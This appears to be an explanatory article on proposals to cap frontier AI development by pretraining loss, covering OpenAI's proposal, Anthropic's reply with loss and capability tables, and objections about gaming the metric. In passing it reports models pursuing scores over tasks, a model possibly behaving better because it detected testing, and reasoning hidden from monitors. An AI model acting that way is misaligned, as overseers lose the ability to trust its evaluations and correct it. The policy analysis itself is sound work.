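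Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but did not know what they would be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the full passage. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

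OpenAI may be close to that range. Its unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's losses fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The company would need almost a year and a half to get from 0.732 to 0.70 at the old rate, and about two and a half months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the sudden change might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that its test data were limited.

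OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

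Perplexity has an important advantage over effective compute, because better training methods lower it automatically and nobody has to agree on an efficiency factor. But developers would have to agree on what to count per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token lower. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 characters, and each has a total loss of 180:

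| | Tokens | Loss per token | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Model B | 250 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

A limit of 0.80 per token would stop B and let A's developer continue. Counting per character solves this, but the result also depends on the test text. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company currently uses its own data and units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of their curves. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of texts.

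### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's own losses. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 机器之心's report gives the figures, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| Company | Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
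|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Pachocki had listed advances outside pre-training among the difficulties with his own proposal. The other difficulties were comparing companies, the lack of a clear link between loss and practical tests, and the fact that nobody knows how low loss can go.

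The second objection is that a developer can make its loss look worse while losing almost no business, because customers do not pay for low loss. It could change how it finishes pre-training or train towards a slightly different objective, then recover the lost performance through reinforcement learning. As an extreme example, Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that appear in the test text. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might struggle with subtler ones, especially where a company had a legitimate reason to change its training method. Kaplan argues that lowering a capability score is harder, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie about it.

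Kaplan also fears that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers riskier. A badly designed exercise can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the task. Anthropic's audits of four models with similar later training found less misbehaviour in those with stronger pre-training, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly concedes, because Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it detected that it was being tested. OpenAI worries, by contrast, that models with stronger pre-training can do more reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects monitoring models to improve as well.

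The first objection is the best supported. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points for the best such models overall. If leading companies' models behave the same way, a perplexity limit could at most halve the rate of progress. Models would still gain about 21 points in three years under the limit, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

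Larsen and colleagues would accept that slowdown as better than none, but they warn about breakout. Researchers could keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. If a company then broke the agreement, or the limit was relaxed, developers could apply those methods all at once and return to something close to the original trend. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into pre-training methods, though such research would be much harder to monitor than a score.

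Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding capability scores taken after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research is done by AI. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies and test unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already suggested publishing AI's share of research, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. On 6 December, Lorica (2026) responded in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. If a limit used several of these measures, the companies would need a rule for cases where the measures conflict, as loss and capability scores do for GPT-4.5 and o3.
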